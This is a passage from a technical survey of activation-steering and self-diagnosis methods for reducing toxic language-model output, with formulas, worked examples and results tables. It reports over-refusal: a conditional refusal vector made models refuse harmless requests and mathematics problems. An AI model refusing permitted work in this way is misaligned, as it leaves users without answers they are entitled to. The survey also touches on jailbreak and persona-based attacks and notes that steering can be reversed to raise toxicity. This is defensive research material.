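where λ is the strength. A negative λ would make the text more toxic.

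Finding v requires running the model once per sentence, without computing gradients. However, v contains every average difference between the two groups of sentences. As with expert units, if the groups differ in more than toxicity, v will also reflect those other differences.

### Three ways to get and add a vector

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition (ActAdd), which builds a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced CAA, which averages over hundreds of pairs. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) introduced ITI, which steers selected attention heads rather than a layer's whole output.

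| Method | Where the vector comes from | Where it goes | Which tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | Difference between two prompts | One layer | The first tokens of the user's prompt |
| CAA | Average difference over many pairs | One layer | Every token after the user's prompt |
| ITI | Linear classifier or difference in means, for each head | The K heads that best detect the concept | Every token |

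ActAdd uses a single pair of prompts, so it is quick to try, and it can be very effective. A vector for weddings raised the share of GPT-2 XL's completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. But the vector also includes any other differences between the two prompts.

CAA reduces this noise by averaging over pairs and by making the two texts in each pair nearly identical. Both contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. CAA reads the activations at that final letter. The letter itself also affects the activations, and this effect cancels only if the answer that shows the behaviour is "A" about as often as "B". Panickssery and colleagues used CAA on seven behaviours of Llama 2 Chat, including refusal and hallucination, but not on toxic language.

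ITI was designed to make a model's answers more truthful. It trains a small linear classifier, called a probe, on each attention head's output. It then ranks the heads by how accurately their probes classify new examples and steers only the top K. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

Of the three original papers, only Turner's tested toxicity, using ActAdd on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. On OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, the average Perspective score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, while the perplexity of the output rose from 8.9 to 13.8. On Llama 3 8B, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108, and perplexity rose from 6.3 to 6.7.

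Even the OPT result may be partly due to differences in sampling. The ActAdd paper reused baseline scores from an earlier paper, apparently including the one for plain OPT. The earlier paper sampled from the whole distribution, whereas the ActAdd runs sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 30% of the probability, and penalised repeated tokens.

### Matching the spread as well as the mean

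A constant shift moves every activation by the same amount, so the shifted values are as spread out as before. If clean text produces a narrower range of values than toxic text, some shifted activations will fall outside the range normal for clean text.

Linear-AcT, the method from *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, corrects the spread too. It borrows from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. For values on a line, the cheapest plan keeps them in order, with the lowest going to the lowest and the highest to the highest. Linear-AcT therefore sorts each unit's toxic activations and its clean ones, pairs them by rank, and fits a straight line through the pairs by least squares:

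T(a) = ωa + β

ω = Σ(aᵢ − m_a)(bᵢ − m_b) / Σ(aᵢ − m_a)²

β = m_b − ωm_a

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the sorted toxic and clean activations of one unit, and m_a and m_b are their means.

Suppose a unit produces 1, 2 and 3 on three toxic sentences and −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on three clean ones. The means are 2 and 0, and the standard deviations, which measure spread, are 1 and 0.5. The line through the pairs has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −1. For an activation of 3,

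- the map gives 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, the highest clean value
- the mean shift gives 3 − 2 = 1, twice the highest clean value

(The paper's printed formula for the slope divides by the clean activations' sum of squares instead of the toxic ones'. This seems to be a misprint, since it would give a slope of 2 here and double the spread instead of halving it.)

In this example the slope equals the ratio of the standard deviations, 0.5/1, which is also the slope of the exact transport map between two normal distributions. In general, Linear-AcT's slope is this ratio times the correlation between the sorted values. The two maps are therefore the same when both distributions have the same shape, and otherwise Linear-AcT's is a little flatter.

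The strength λ blends the old value with the new one:

(1 − λ)a + λT(a)

At half strength, the activation of 3 becomes 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75. Strength 0 changes nothing and strength 1 applies the full map, so 1 is a natural default. A steering vector's coefficient has no upper limit. In the paper's toxicity tests, ITI worked best at a strength of 8 on Gemma 2 2B and 3 on Llama 3 8B, while Linear-AcT worked best at 1 on both.

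To reduce toxicity, Linear-AcT changes an activation only if it lies within the range seen on the toxic sentences. In the example, an activation of 0 stays at 0, whereas the unrestricted map would move it to −1. This restriction only slightly reduces the damage to clean text, because most units separate toxic and clean text poorly, so the activation ranges for the two must overlap heavily. Later methods instead check whether the text is toxic before they intervene.

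Storing two numbers per unit takes less than a megabyte for Gemma 2 2B. If the strength is fixed, the user can write the map into the weights of a preceding linear layer, as with AurA, so that it adds no computation.

### What the transport map adds

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* compares methods including ActAdd, ITI and Mean-AcT, a version of the new method that only shifts the mean. The RoBERTa classifier scored the continuations. The experimenters chose the intervention strength that gave the least toxicity while raising Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1 point. Before any intervention, Gemma 2 2B had a perplexity of 13.98 and scored 53.1% on MMLU, while Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 9.06 and scored 65.3%.

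| Model | Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity change | MMLU change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 4.17% | | |
| | ActAdd | 3.96% | +0.72 | −0.1 |
| | ITI | 0.74% | +0.92 | −0.5 |
| | Mean-AcT | 0.54% | +0.23 | −1.5 |
| | Linear-AcT | 0.56% | +0.81 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 5.80% | | |
| | ActAdd | 5.57% | +0.65 | +0.2 |
| | ITI | 1.60% | +0.42 | −0.6 |
| | Mean-AcT | 1.38% | +0.49 | −0.7 |
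| | Linear-AcT | 1.35% | +0.49 | −0.8 |

Linear-AcT and Mean-AcT both reduce toxicity much more than ActAdd and slightly more than ITI. Linear-AcT has no measurable advantage over Mean-AcT on toxicity, even though Mean-AcT only shifts the activations and doesn't correct their spread. Mean-AcT also does slightly less damage to perplexity and MMLU on Gemma 2 2B. On TruthfulQA, Linear-AcT is slightly better than Mean-AcT on both models.

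Less obvious choices seem to matter more, such as how to reduce a sentence's many activations to one number per unit. AurA takes the highest activation. Doing this with Linear-AcT on Gemma 2 2B gave 1.8% toxicity and lowered MMLU to 47.0%, while averaging over the tokens gave 0.7% toxicity and 51.9% MMLU.

The size of the reduction also depends on which model scores the text. When an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, rather than the RoBERTa classifier, scored the same continuations, Linear-AcT's reductions shrank from factors of 7.5 and 4.3 to factors of 3.2 and 2.2.

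### When one layer's change reaches the next

ActAdd and CAA each intervene at one layer, but Linear-AcT intervenes at many, so later layers receive activations that earlier interventions have already changed. Suppose a unit in layer 1 averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on clean text, and a unit in layer 2 copies it. Measured on the unaltered model, both units appear to need a shift of −2. If both shifts are applied, the first brings layer 1's toxic average to 0, layer 2 copies the 0, and the second shift moves layer 2's average to −2, as far from the clean average as it was at the start.

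Something like this may have happened in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (2025), where Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues applied CAA to every layer of DeepSeek-7B. Toxicity nearly vanished, but perplexity rose from 8.49 to over 1,000 and MMLU fell to 23%, about what guessing would give. Applying CAA only to the middle layer left the model usable but did not reduce toxicity.

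Fitting the layers in order solves the problem in the two-layer example. The user fits the first layer's shift, runs the model again with that shift in place, and measures the second layer. The second layer's toxic average is now 0, so it needs no shift. Linear-AcT fits every layer this way. In all six comparisons in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, fitting in order gave slightly lower classifier toxicity than fitting all layers at once, but the differences were smaller than the variation between runs, and Wikipedia perplexity was slightly higher each time.

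Even when the maps are fitted in sequence, an early layer's map is chosen without accounting for its effects on later layers, so a map that looks ideal at layer 3 may produce a strange input for layer 10. Rodríguez and colleagues proposed LinEAS, which uses the same kind of straight-line map for each unit but fits all the maps together. For every unit in the chosen layers, it sorts the altered toxic activations and the clean ones, then averages the squared differences between values of equal rank. The loss is the sum of these averages over all units and layers. Gradient descent adjusts every map at once to reduce this loss, which includes any worsening at layer 10 caused by a change at layer 3.

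LinEAS is a borderline case of self-conditioning because it keeps the model's own weights frozen but uses gradients to train the added maps, much like a LoRA adapter. It is also slower to fit than Linear-AcT. With 32 toxic and 32 clean sentences, LinEAS took 564 seconds and Linear-AcT took 16.

The following results use those 64 sentences. The first toxicity column is for RealToxicityPrompts and the second is for Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a harder set of 2,546 prompts.

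| Model | Method | Toxicity | Toxicity, TET | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | None | 3.00% | 23.09% | 13.67 | 60.95% |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.50% | 13.88% | 13.88 | 60.09% |
| | LinEAS | 1.07% | 12.70% | 14.10 | 59.97% |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 4.00% | 13.39% | 14.79 | 53.03% |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.60% | 7.76% | 14.78 | 52.43% |
| | LinEAS | 0.73% | 4.02% | 15.46 | 52.22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 4.30% | 18.62% | 8.49 | 48.31% |
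| | Linear-AcT | 2.23% | 11.08% | 8.67 | 47.71% |
| | LinEAS | 2.30% | 12.09% | 8.38 | 48.13% |
| Qwen-7B | None | 3.92% | 25.16% | 10.67 | 74.26% |
| | Linear-AcT | 2.25% | 16.04% | 10.77 | 73.56% |
| | LinEAS | 1.88% | 15.39% | 10.83 | 73.56% |

LinEAS is clearly better on Gemma 2 2B, although it raises perplexity more. It is modestly better on the two Qwen models, and the two methods perform about equally on DeepSeek-7B. The small sample may put Linear-AcT at a disadvantage. It reduced toxicity on Gemma 2 2B by a factor of 2.5 in this comparison, compared with 7.5 in its own paper, which typically used hundreds of sentences and steered a different type of layer in that model.

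A second advantage of fitting the maps together is that the loss can penalize every unit that a map changes. On Qwen-7B, Rodríguez and colleagues found that LinEAS could leave about 99% of the units unchanged and still reduce toxicity just as much, with slightly better perplexity and MMLU scores. The number of gradient steps also matters, since the effect was weak after 100 steps and the model was losing quality after 10,000.

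LinEAS's loss only measures what happens to toxic sentences, so it doesn't penalize changes to clean text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* tried using the same loss to learn when to intervene as well, but the learned strength ended up close to 1 on all text. The paper had to add a separate penalty for changing the activations of clean sentences.

Steering can also account for later layers without training any maps. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* reports that each layer behaves almost like a linear function near the activations it usually receives, so a matrix of derivatives can predict how a small shift at one layer will change the next. The method finds the difference in means at every layer, then uses a standard technique from control engineering to choose shifts that reach the target without being larger than necessary.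 The size of each shift depends on how far the current activation is from the target. In the paper's experiments, this method led to less toxicity than earlier steering methods.

### Several shifts instead of one

A difference in means treats toxic text as a single cloud of points. But slurs, threats and sexual insults might form separate clouds, in which case a single shift can fail completely.

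Suppose toxic activations lie around (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and clean ones around (2, −1) and (−2, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero and a steering vector does nothing. Linear-AcT doesn't help either, because it treats each unit separately and each unit takes the same values on toxic and clean text. Simply subtracting 2 from the second unit near (2, 1) and adding 2 to it near (−2, −1) would move the toxic activations to the clean clusters.

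*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (CHaRS; Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) groups the activations for each of two contrasting concepts, such as toxic and clean text, into clusters. It then finds the way to move one set of cluster centres onto the other with the least overall movement. One toxic cluster can be matched partly to several clean ones, and each match gives a shift. CHaRS moves a new activation by a weighted average of these shifts, giving the most weight to the clusters nearest to it.

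Abdullaev and colleagues tested CHaRS on toxicity, jailbreaking and image style, using open-weight language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They report that it reduced toxic output further than earlier methods that fit layers in order, without worsening perplexity or performance on other tasks. They also found clusters in the activations of two instruction-tuned models on harmful instructions, which is some evidence that the idea fits real data. But clustering leaves fewer examples for estimating each centre, about eight if 32 toxic sentences are divided into four clusters.

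### Giving some sentences more weight

Every method so far weights all labelled sentences equally, even if some barely express the concept. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) gives them different weights. If the three clean sentences in the Linear-AcT example had weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the target mean would be 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2 instead of the 0 that equal weights give.

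The weights come from influence functions, which estimate how a model's predictions would change if one example had counted for more in training. To measure the concept, the researchers write prompts with two endings, one with the concept and one without. For the concept "giraffe", a woman looks out of the window and sees something elegant and tall, which is either a "striding giraffe" or a "soaring cloud". A sentence gets a high score if training on it would make endings with the concept more likely relative to those without it, while changing little else that the model predicts.

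Each sentence has a separate score for each layer, so it can get a large weight in one layer and almost none in another. A temperature setting controls how unequal the weights are, from giving the highest-scoring sentence all the weight to weighting all sentences equally. Dixon and colleagues applied the weights to both Linear-AcT and LinEAS.

Dixon and colleagues report that their method outperforms existing transport methods on toxicity, concept induction and truthfulness, while largely preserving perplexity and MMLU scores. They also found that influence scores rank sentences very differently from a simple comparison of activations. The scores therefore contain different information, but the difference alone doesn't show that this information is better. They also acknowledge earlier doubts about how reliable influence functions are in deep networks. The method is less simple than steering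 because it needs gradients for every sentence and an approximation of the loss function's curvature.

### The assumption that concepts are directions

Adding a vector makes the most sense if a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. Turner and colleagues state this assumption and hypothesise that a concept's direction stays roughly the same across many inputs. They take the success of ActAdd as evidence that models use such directions.

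Two parts of the assumption matter for steering. The first is that moving further along a direction strengthens the same concept, as a user expects when increasing the steering strength. The second is that adding two vectors combines their concepts, so a vector against toxicity and one for formal language should together produce non-toxic, formal text.

Hewitt built counterexamples to both parts. The vector mentioned earlier, which steers towards a different task at each of four strengths, contradicts the first. For the second, he found two vectors that each steer towards their own task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

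Hewitt considers the objection that ordinary steering vectors may behave more predictably than specially trained ones. He replies that averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are no more natural than trained vectors, and cites research in which vectors found by gradient descent steered better than differences in means while preserving quality. He accepts that his examples don't rule out ordinary directions for some concepts. They do show that the network doesn't force a direction to keep one meaning, so whether a particular vector does has to be tested.

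Less contrived results support the same conclusion. When Panickssery and colleagues added a sycophancy vector to Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of a sycophantic answer fell from 0.63 to 0.60. Subtracting the vector instead lowered it to 0.56. The drop from adding the vector is small and comes from 50 questions, but adding a direction that represented greater sycophancy should have raised the probability.

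Interventions can also fail when combined. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted separate maps for concepts such as "night" and "football" on Gemma 2 2B, then applied them in pairs. A single Linear-AcT map produced its concept in 82% of sentences on average, but two applied together produced both concepts in only 1.3%. With LinEAS maps, the figure for pairs was 19% at best. A map against insults and a map against threats may therefore not work when a model uses both.

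## Intervening only when harmful content is detected

A steering vector that moves toxic activations onto clean ones also moves activations that are already clean. In the two-unit example from the previous section, adding (−1, −1) corrects the toxic values but also moves the clean ones, (2, 0) and (0, 2), to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which neither toxic nor clean text produces. Most text is harmless, so most of a constant intervention's changes have no benefit.

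The damage can be obvious. In one *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* experiment, the researchers steered a model away from bananas (an inoffensive stand-in for toxic text) and towards refusals. Under a constant CAA vector, the model continued "Once upon a time" with a remark about creating an instance of a "User" class in a program.

Alternatively, the strength of the intervention can depend on the text. The user can build a detector from the same activations used to compute the steering vector, so they don't need an outside classifier.

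### One switch for a whole text

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced conditional activation steering (CAST), which uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v makes the model refuse a request, and the condition vector c helps to detect whether the request is harmful. For an activation h, the method computes

s = cos(h, projection of h onto c)

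and replaces h with h + αv if s is above a threshold θ. Otherwise it leaves h alone. The projection is the part of h that lies along c. For example, if h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and s is 0.6. At some layers, harmful prompts have the lower values of s, so the method steers when s is below θ instead.

To find c, Lee and colleagues used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and as many harmless instructions from the public Alpaca collection. They took the direction along which the activations for the two sets vary most. They then searched for the combination of layer, threshold and direction of comparison (above or below) with the highest F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the detector's alarms that are correct and the share of harmful prompts it catches. The researchers chose the steering strength and the steered layers by hand.

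On new prompts, CAST raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 45.8% to 90.7% on Qwen 1.5 Chat, from 53.1% to 86.2% on OLMo SFT, and from 19.3% to 83.3% on Hermes 2 Pro. The refusal rate for harmless requests rose by only 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points. Without the condition, the same refusal vector also made models refuse harmless requests, such as naming two countries that use the euro.

According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the authors' implementation checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. Steering therefore never switches on if a harmless prompt leads to a toxic continuation.

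### What each error costs

Suppose a detector misses 10% of toxic tokens and fires on 5% of clean ones. In an invented text of 10,000 tokens, 200 of them toxic, the counts are:

| | Toxic tokens | Clean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Detector fires | 180 | 490 |
| Detector doesn't fire | 20 | 9,310 |

The model gets no steering at the 20 missed tokens, however high the user sets the strength. The 490 false alarms reduce fluency. If altering a clean token lowers its log-probability by 0.1 on average, a constant intervention raises perplexity on the clean tokens by about 10.5%. With the detector, the average loss per clean token is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and perplexity rises by 0.5%. The detector therefore prevents nearly all of this increase in perplexity on clean tokens, even though 73% of its alarms are false.

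Those false alarms would have little effect on F1 in a test with equal numbers of toxic and clean tokens. The detector's F1 would be 0.92 in that test, but it is 0.41 on the invented text. CAST's search for a threshold uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so the threshold it finds may cause too many false alarms when harmful prompts are rare.

Errors do more harm when a single check decides whether to intervene on a whole text. At the same rates, 5% of harmless prompts would get the intervention throughout the text, and 10% of harmful ones would get none. If the intervention is a refusal, each false alarm leaves the user without an answer.

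Missed detections also limit how far toxicity can fall. When the DSAS researchers fitted CAST to three small models, its F1 was only 70–73%. On Gemma 2 2B, it reduced toxicity from 18.5% to 14.1%. They report that increasing the steering strength doesn't help much when the detector rarely switches steering on.

### A separate strength for every token and layer

Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), from December 2025, replaces the switch with a number between 0 and 1. At each steered layer, the method computes a gate g from the current token's activation a, and uses it to blend the original activation with the steered one:

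g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

a ← (1 − g)a + gT(a)

T can be any of the interventions from the previous section. For a steering vector, T(a) is a + λv, so the blend simplifies to a + gλv. A gate of 0.1 applies a tenth of the usual shift.

The user has to fit w and b for each layer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* does this with 32 toxic sentences and 32 clean ones, plus another 32 clean sentences for fitting T. The labels apply to whole sentences, so the method averages each sentence's token activations. It compresses each average to five numbers and fits a logistic regression to them, which leaves six parameters per layer. The fitted regression can be converted into a single w and b for the full activation.

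Depending on the model, these gates correctly classified 76–80% of 600 new comments, half of which were toxic. They can also pick out individual toxic words to some extent. In 2,000 posts where people had marked the toxic passages, a marked token got a higher gate value than an unmarked token in the same post 70–76% of the time. These results are respectable for a detector fitted to 64 sentences, but the gates make many more errors than the invented detector above.

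A gate at every layer also reduces overcorrection. In the earlier two-layer example, the second layer would receive an activation that already looks clean, so its gate would be low and its shift small.

The researchers tested DSAS with CAA, ITI and LinEAS on the TET prompts, averaging over four random seeds. They ran each method at strength 1 without gates and strength 2 with them. At some layer positions the two versions reached nearly the same toxicity, which makes their costs easy to compare. These results are for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with steering applied to the whole output of each layer:

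| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.50% | 13.65 | 60.83% |
| CAA | 6.63% | 17.24 | 55.62% |
| CAA with DSAS | 6.42% | 14.38 | 59.66% |
| ITI | 8.66% | 17.57 | 53.57% |
| ITI with DSAS | 8.29% | 14.62 | 59.30% |
| LinEAS | 11.67% | 14.64 | 58.82% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 11.40% | 14.50 | 60.08% |

The gates removed most of the damage from CAA and ITI. LinEAS did less damage without gates, so the gates had less to remove.

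In their main comparison, the researchers instead steered the output of the attention part of each layer. They chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3%, both relative to the unaltered model. The figures are toxicity on TET:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.50% | 18.53% | 29.39% |
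| CAST | 11.46% | 14.07% | 11.13% |
| CAA | 13.67% | 4.51% | 14.19% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.64% | 3.48% | 9.79% |
| ITI | 16.50% | 6.97% | 18.76% |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.79% | 3.17% | 13.84% |
| LinEAS | 9.78% | 6.50% | 15.57% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 3.98% | 2.26% | 12.80% |

Gating helped in all nine pairs, though on Qwen 2.5 7B CAST did better than gated ITI and gated LinEAS.

The gates didn't always help in other settings. The researchers tried four positions within the layers on the two smaller models, which gave 24 pairs. They counted 18 as clear improvements and five as inconclusive, with LinEAS used in four of those five. In the remaining pair, CAA broke Qwen 2.5 1.5B with or without gates, giving 0% toxicity but perplexity over 100. On Qwen 2.5 7B, training the gates and the LinEAS maps together was no better than plain LinEAS when the gates used the sigmoid function above.

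DSAS also adds computation during generation, because its gate depends on the current token and the user can't write it into the weights as with AurA. For single texts on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, generation slowed from 26.9 tokens per second to 26.2 with CAA alone and 24.9 with CAA and gates.

### A separate gate for every coordinate

When a gate opens, DSAS applies the whole steering vector, including coordinates that carry no information about toxicity or already have a normal value for clean text. *GAPS*, from September 2026, adds two filters that leave these coordinates unchanged.

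One filter is fixed in advance. It keeps coordinate d only if

|AUROC_d − 0.5| > 7σ, where σ = √((N₁ + N₂ + 1) / (12N₁N₂))

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of toxic and clean examples, and σ is the standard deviation AUROC would have if the coordinate were unrelated to toxicity. With 5,000 examples of each kind, as in the toxicity experiment, σ is 0.0058, so the filter keeps coordinates with an AUROC below 0.46 or above 0.54. Unlike AurA, the filter includes coordinates whose activation drops on toxic text.

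The other filter depends on the current token. For each coordinate, the user fits one normal distribution to its activations on toxic text and another to its activations on clean text. The method steers the coordinate only if its current value is more likely under the toxic distribution. Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 2 on toxic text and 0 on clean text, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The threshold is then 1, so the method steers the coordinate if its value is 1.8 but not if it is 0.4.

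The complete update is

h ← h + αg(h)(m ⊙ r(h)) ⊙ v

where g is the gate from CAST or DSAS, m and r hold a 1 or a 0 for each coordinate according to the two filters, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Apart from g, the user only has to compute AUROCs, means and variances.

The dividing line assumes that toxic and clean text are equally common, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. If only a tenth of the text were toxic, Bayes' rule would move the line in the example from 1 to 2.1, above the average for toxic text. Keeping the line at 1 would then make the filter steer many coordinates that more probably reflect clean text.

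The toxicity experiment used 500 toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, with 10 continuations each, so each score is based on 5,000 continuations. The models were Qwen 3 1.7B and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B, with steering only at layer 15. The limits on quality loss were the same as in the DSAS comparison, but here the MMLU score is the average probability the model assigns to the correct answer, rather than the share of questions it gets right.

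| Model | Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 6.52% | 16.06 | 0.586 |
| | CAST | 3.70% | 15.88 | 0.570 |
| | CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 15.70 | 0.569 |
| | DSAS | 3.52% | 15.76 | 0.573 |
| | DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 16.54 | 0.569 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | None | 6.42% | 13.43 | 0.539 |
| | CAST | 3.56% | 14.00 | 0.550 |
| | CAST with GAPS | 2.12% | 14.02 | 0.546 |
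| | DSAS | 4.06% | 13.80 | 0.545 |
| | DSAS with GAPS | 2.32% | 14.07 | 0.538 |

The best result, 0.48%, is 24 toxic continuations out of 5,000, few enough for the classifier's mistakes to matter. It may also be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the factor of 7 using the same model, layer and task. The average over 15 limits on lost quality was 0.57%, still far below the rate with DSAS alone.

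Most of the improvement comes from the filter that depends on the current token. On Qwen 3 1.7B, adding the fixed filter raised toxicity slightly, from 1.86% to 2.32%. At equal toxicity, all the methods had similar MMLU scores on this model over most of the range. On Gemma 3 4B, the extra filters made no difference to MMLU when the task was to remove a concept such as "football".

### A floor along one direction

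Activation capping uses the same direction for detection and correction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and its research partners, developed it in *The Assistant Axis* for instruction-tuned models that slip out of their usual role as a helpful assistant. They had models answer questions normally and while playing characters from a list of 275, such as a ghost, a pirate or a reviewer. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for full role-play from the average for normal answers to get a direction they called the Assistant Axis.

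With v as this direction scaled to length 1, capping replaces an activation h with

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

The product h · v measures how far h lies towards the assistant end. Despite its name, the method sets a floor of τ on this value. If τ is 5 and h · v is 3, the minimum is −2, so the method adds 2v, which raises h · v to 5. If h · v is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

Capping requires fitting the direction, the floor τ and the range of layers. Lu and colleagues got the best results with τ at the 25th percentile of the values in their recorded answers, which included normal answers and role-play. This was close to the average for normal answers, so capping probably also shifts many of them a little.

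The researchers tested 1,100 prompts that asked the model to adopt a persona and then made a harmful request. Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% on Qwen 3 32B (layers 46 to 53 of 64) and Llama 3.3 70B (layers 56 to 71 of 80). Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and a few rose slightly. Some of these tests require written answers, so they are better evidence of preserved quality than MMLU alone. But the researchers tried many combinations of layers and floors and chose the best using the same kinds of tests, so the true reduction is probably somewhat smaller than 60%.

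The axis measures distance from the assistant role, which is only loosely related to harm. The "angel" and "demon" personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies. However, the detector needs no examples of harmful text, and capping also helped in conversations with no jailbreak. In one, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it identified signs of serious distress.

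### Whether a fitted detector counts as retraining

All four methods leave the language model's weights unchanged, and the user can turn them off at any time. They count as self-conditioning by the definition used here, because the detector takes the model's own activations as input and fitting it doesn't train the model. CAST, GAPS's filters and capping require only averages, counts and searches over settings. DSAS trains only six additional parameters per layer.

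The distinction becomes less useful as the number of fitted parameters grows. The jointly trained version of DSAS is a borderline case, like LinEAS, because it uses gradients to adjust both the gates and the maps. *AlphaSteer* (2025) also leaves the model's weights frozen, but it learns a transformation whose parameter count grows with the square of the layer's width, or about 5 million per steered layer for a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. With 32 examples of each kind it can easily overfit, and the DSAS paper attributes AlphaSteer's weaker results in its tests to this.

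### Text unlike the examples

A detector can miss harmful content or flag harmless content when the text is unfamiliar. CAST's harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, which had also supplied its harmless examples. When *AlphaSteer* applied CAST to two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy fell to 0% on every model tested. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST classified most of the problems as harmful, so the model refused to answer them.

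The formula for s may partly explain this. It equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c, and on Llama 3.1 8B the method steers when s is low. (In practice, CAST also applies a squashing function to the projection, which should matter little when values are small.) Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so text unrelated to c will tend to have a low s and trigger a refusal.

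Capping has a similar weakness with other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, compared Qwen 3 32B's normal answers in 31 languages with a floor calibrated on English. On average, only the English answers were above the floor. In the other 30 languages, capping would alter the model's ordinary state, most of all in languages with little text on the web. They didn't measure whether this makes the answers worse. The English axis carried over to other languages better than the floor did. Steering along it reduced harmful replies almost as much as steering along each language's own axis.

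If a harm is absent from the training examples, the detector may not fire, and the model then writes what it would have written anyway. A constant vector would still change the activations, though that might not help. DSAS has some protection against poor training data. When the researchers added heavy noise to the activations used to fit the gates, the gates settled near 0.5 and the method behaved like constant steering at half strength. But the gate may still rate an unfamiliar harm as clean with high confidence. The DSAS and GAPS experiments on harmful text covered only toxic language, so they don't show how often this would happen.

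Lee and colleagues also tried reversing the condition, so that the model refuses everything outside one permitted subject. This worked even on four kinds of request that were not in their examples: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. It worked better when the permitted category was easy to distinguish from the others, such as hate speech, than when it was not, such as legal opinions. The approach could suit a chatbot for health questions, but a general assistant has no single permitted subject to detect.

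## Using the model's own judgement to avoid harmful continuations

Conditional steering uses labelled examples to build the gates and condition vectors that detect toxic text. A pretrained model's training data contains many passages in which people call other text rude, racist or threatening, so a user can try describing the harm in words and using the model's own predictions to detect it, often without labelled examples.

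### Asking the model about a text

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, tested whether pretrained models can recognise faults in a text. They put the text in quotation marks, added a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?", and looked at the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Their estimate of the probability that text x has fault y is

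p(y | x) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.03 and "No" 0.01, the estimate is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75, regardless of the probabilities of other words. This estimate replaces the factor that earlier methods took from an outside classifier. Schick and colleagues call the procedure self-diagnosis.

They tested it on six attributes that Perspective API scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and identity attacks. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 GPT-2 texts with the highest API scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, then checked how often a model's answer matched the API's label. GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any attribute. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7%. The largest model, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, reached 87.3%. T5 differs from GPT-2 in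 more than size, but accuracy also rose with size within each family.

These accuracies probably overstate how well the models would do on ordinary text, because the test left out texts with middling scores. The labels also contain the API's mistakes. On toxicity, GPT-2 XL's estimates correlated at 0.64 with the API's scores, about the same as the 0.65 that Gehman and colleagues found between the API and human annotators on a small sample.

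The wording of the question mattered too. Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" made nearly every model perform much worse. When the question asked only about "toxic language", with no definition, the smaller models did no better than chance, but the larger ones still did reasonably well.

The simplest way to use self-diagnosis is to generate several texts and discard those that the model labels as toxic. This wastes the computation spent on the discarded texts, and it fails if every text is toxic.

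### Lowering the tokens that a harmful prompt makes more likely

Schick and colleagues' second method, self-debiasing, acts before the model has written the harmful text. At each token, the user runs the model on the text so far and gets the usual distribution p. The user then runs it again with a sentence in front that encourages the fault, such as "The following text contains a threat:", and gets a second distribution q. For each token w, the method computes

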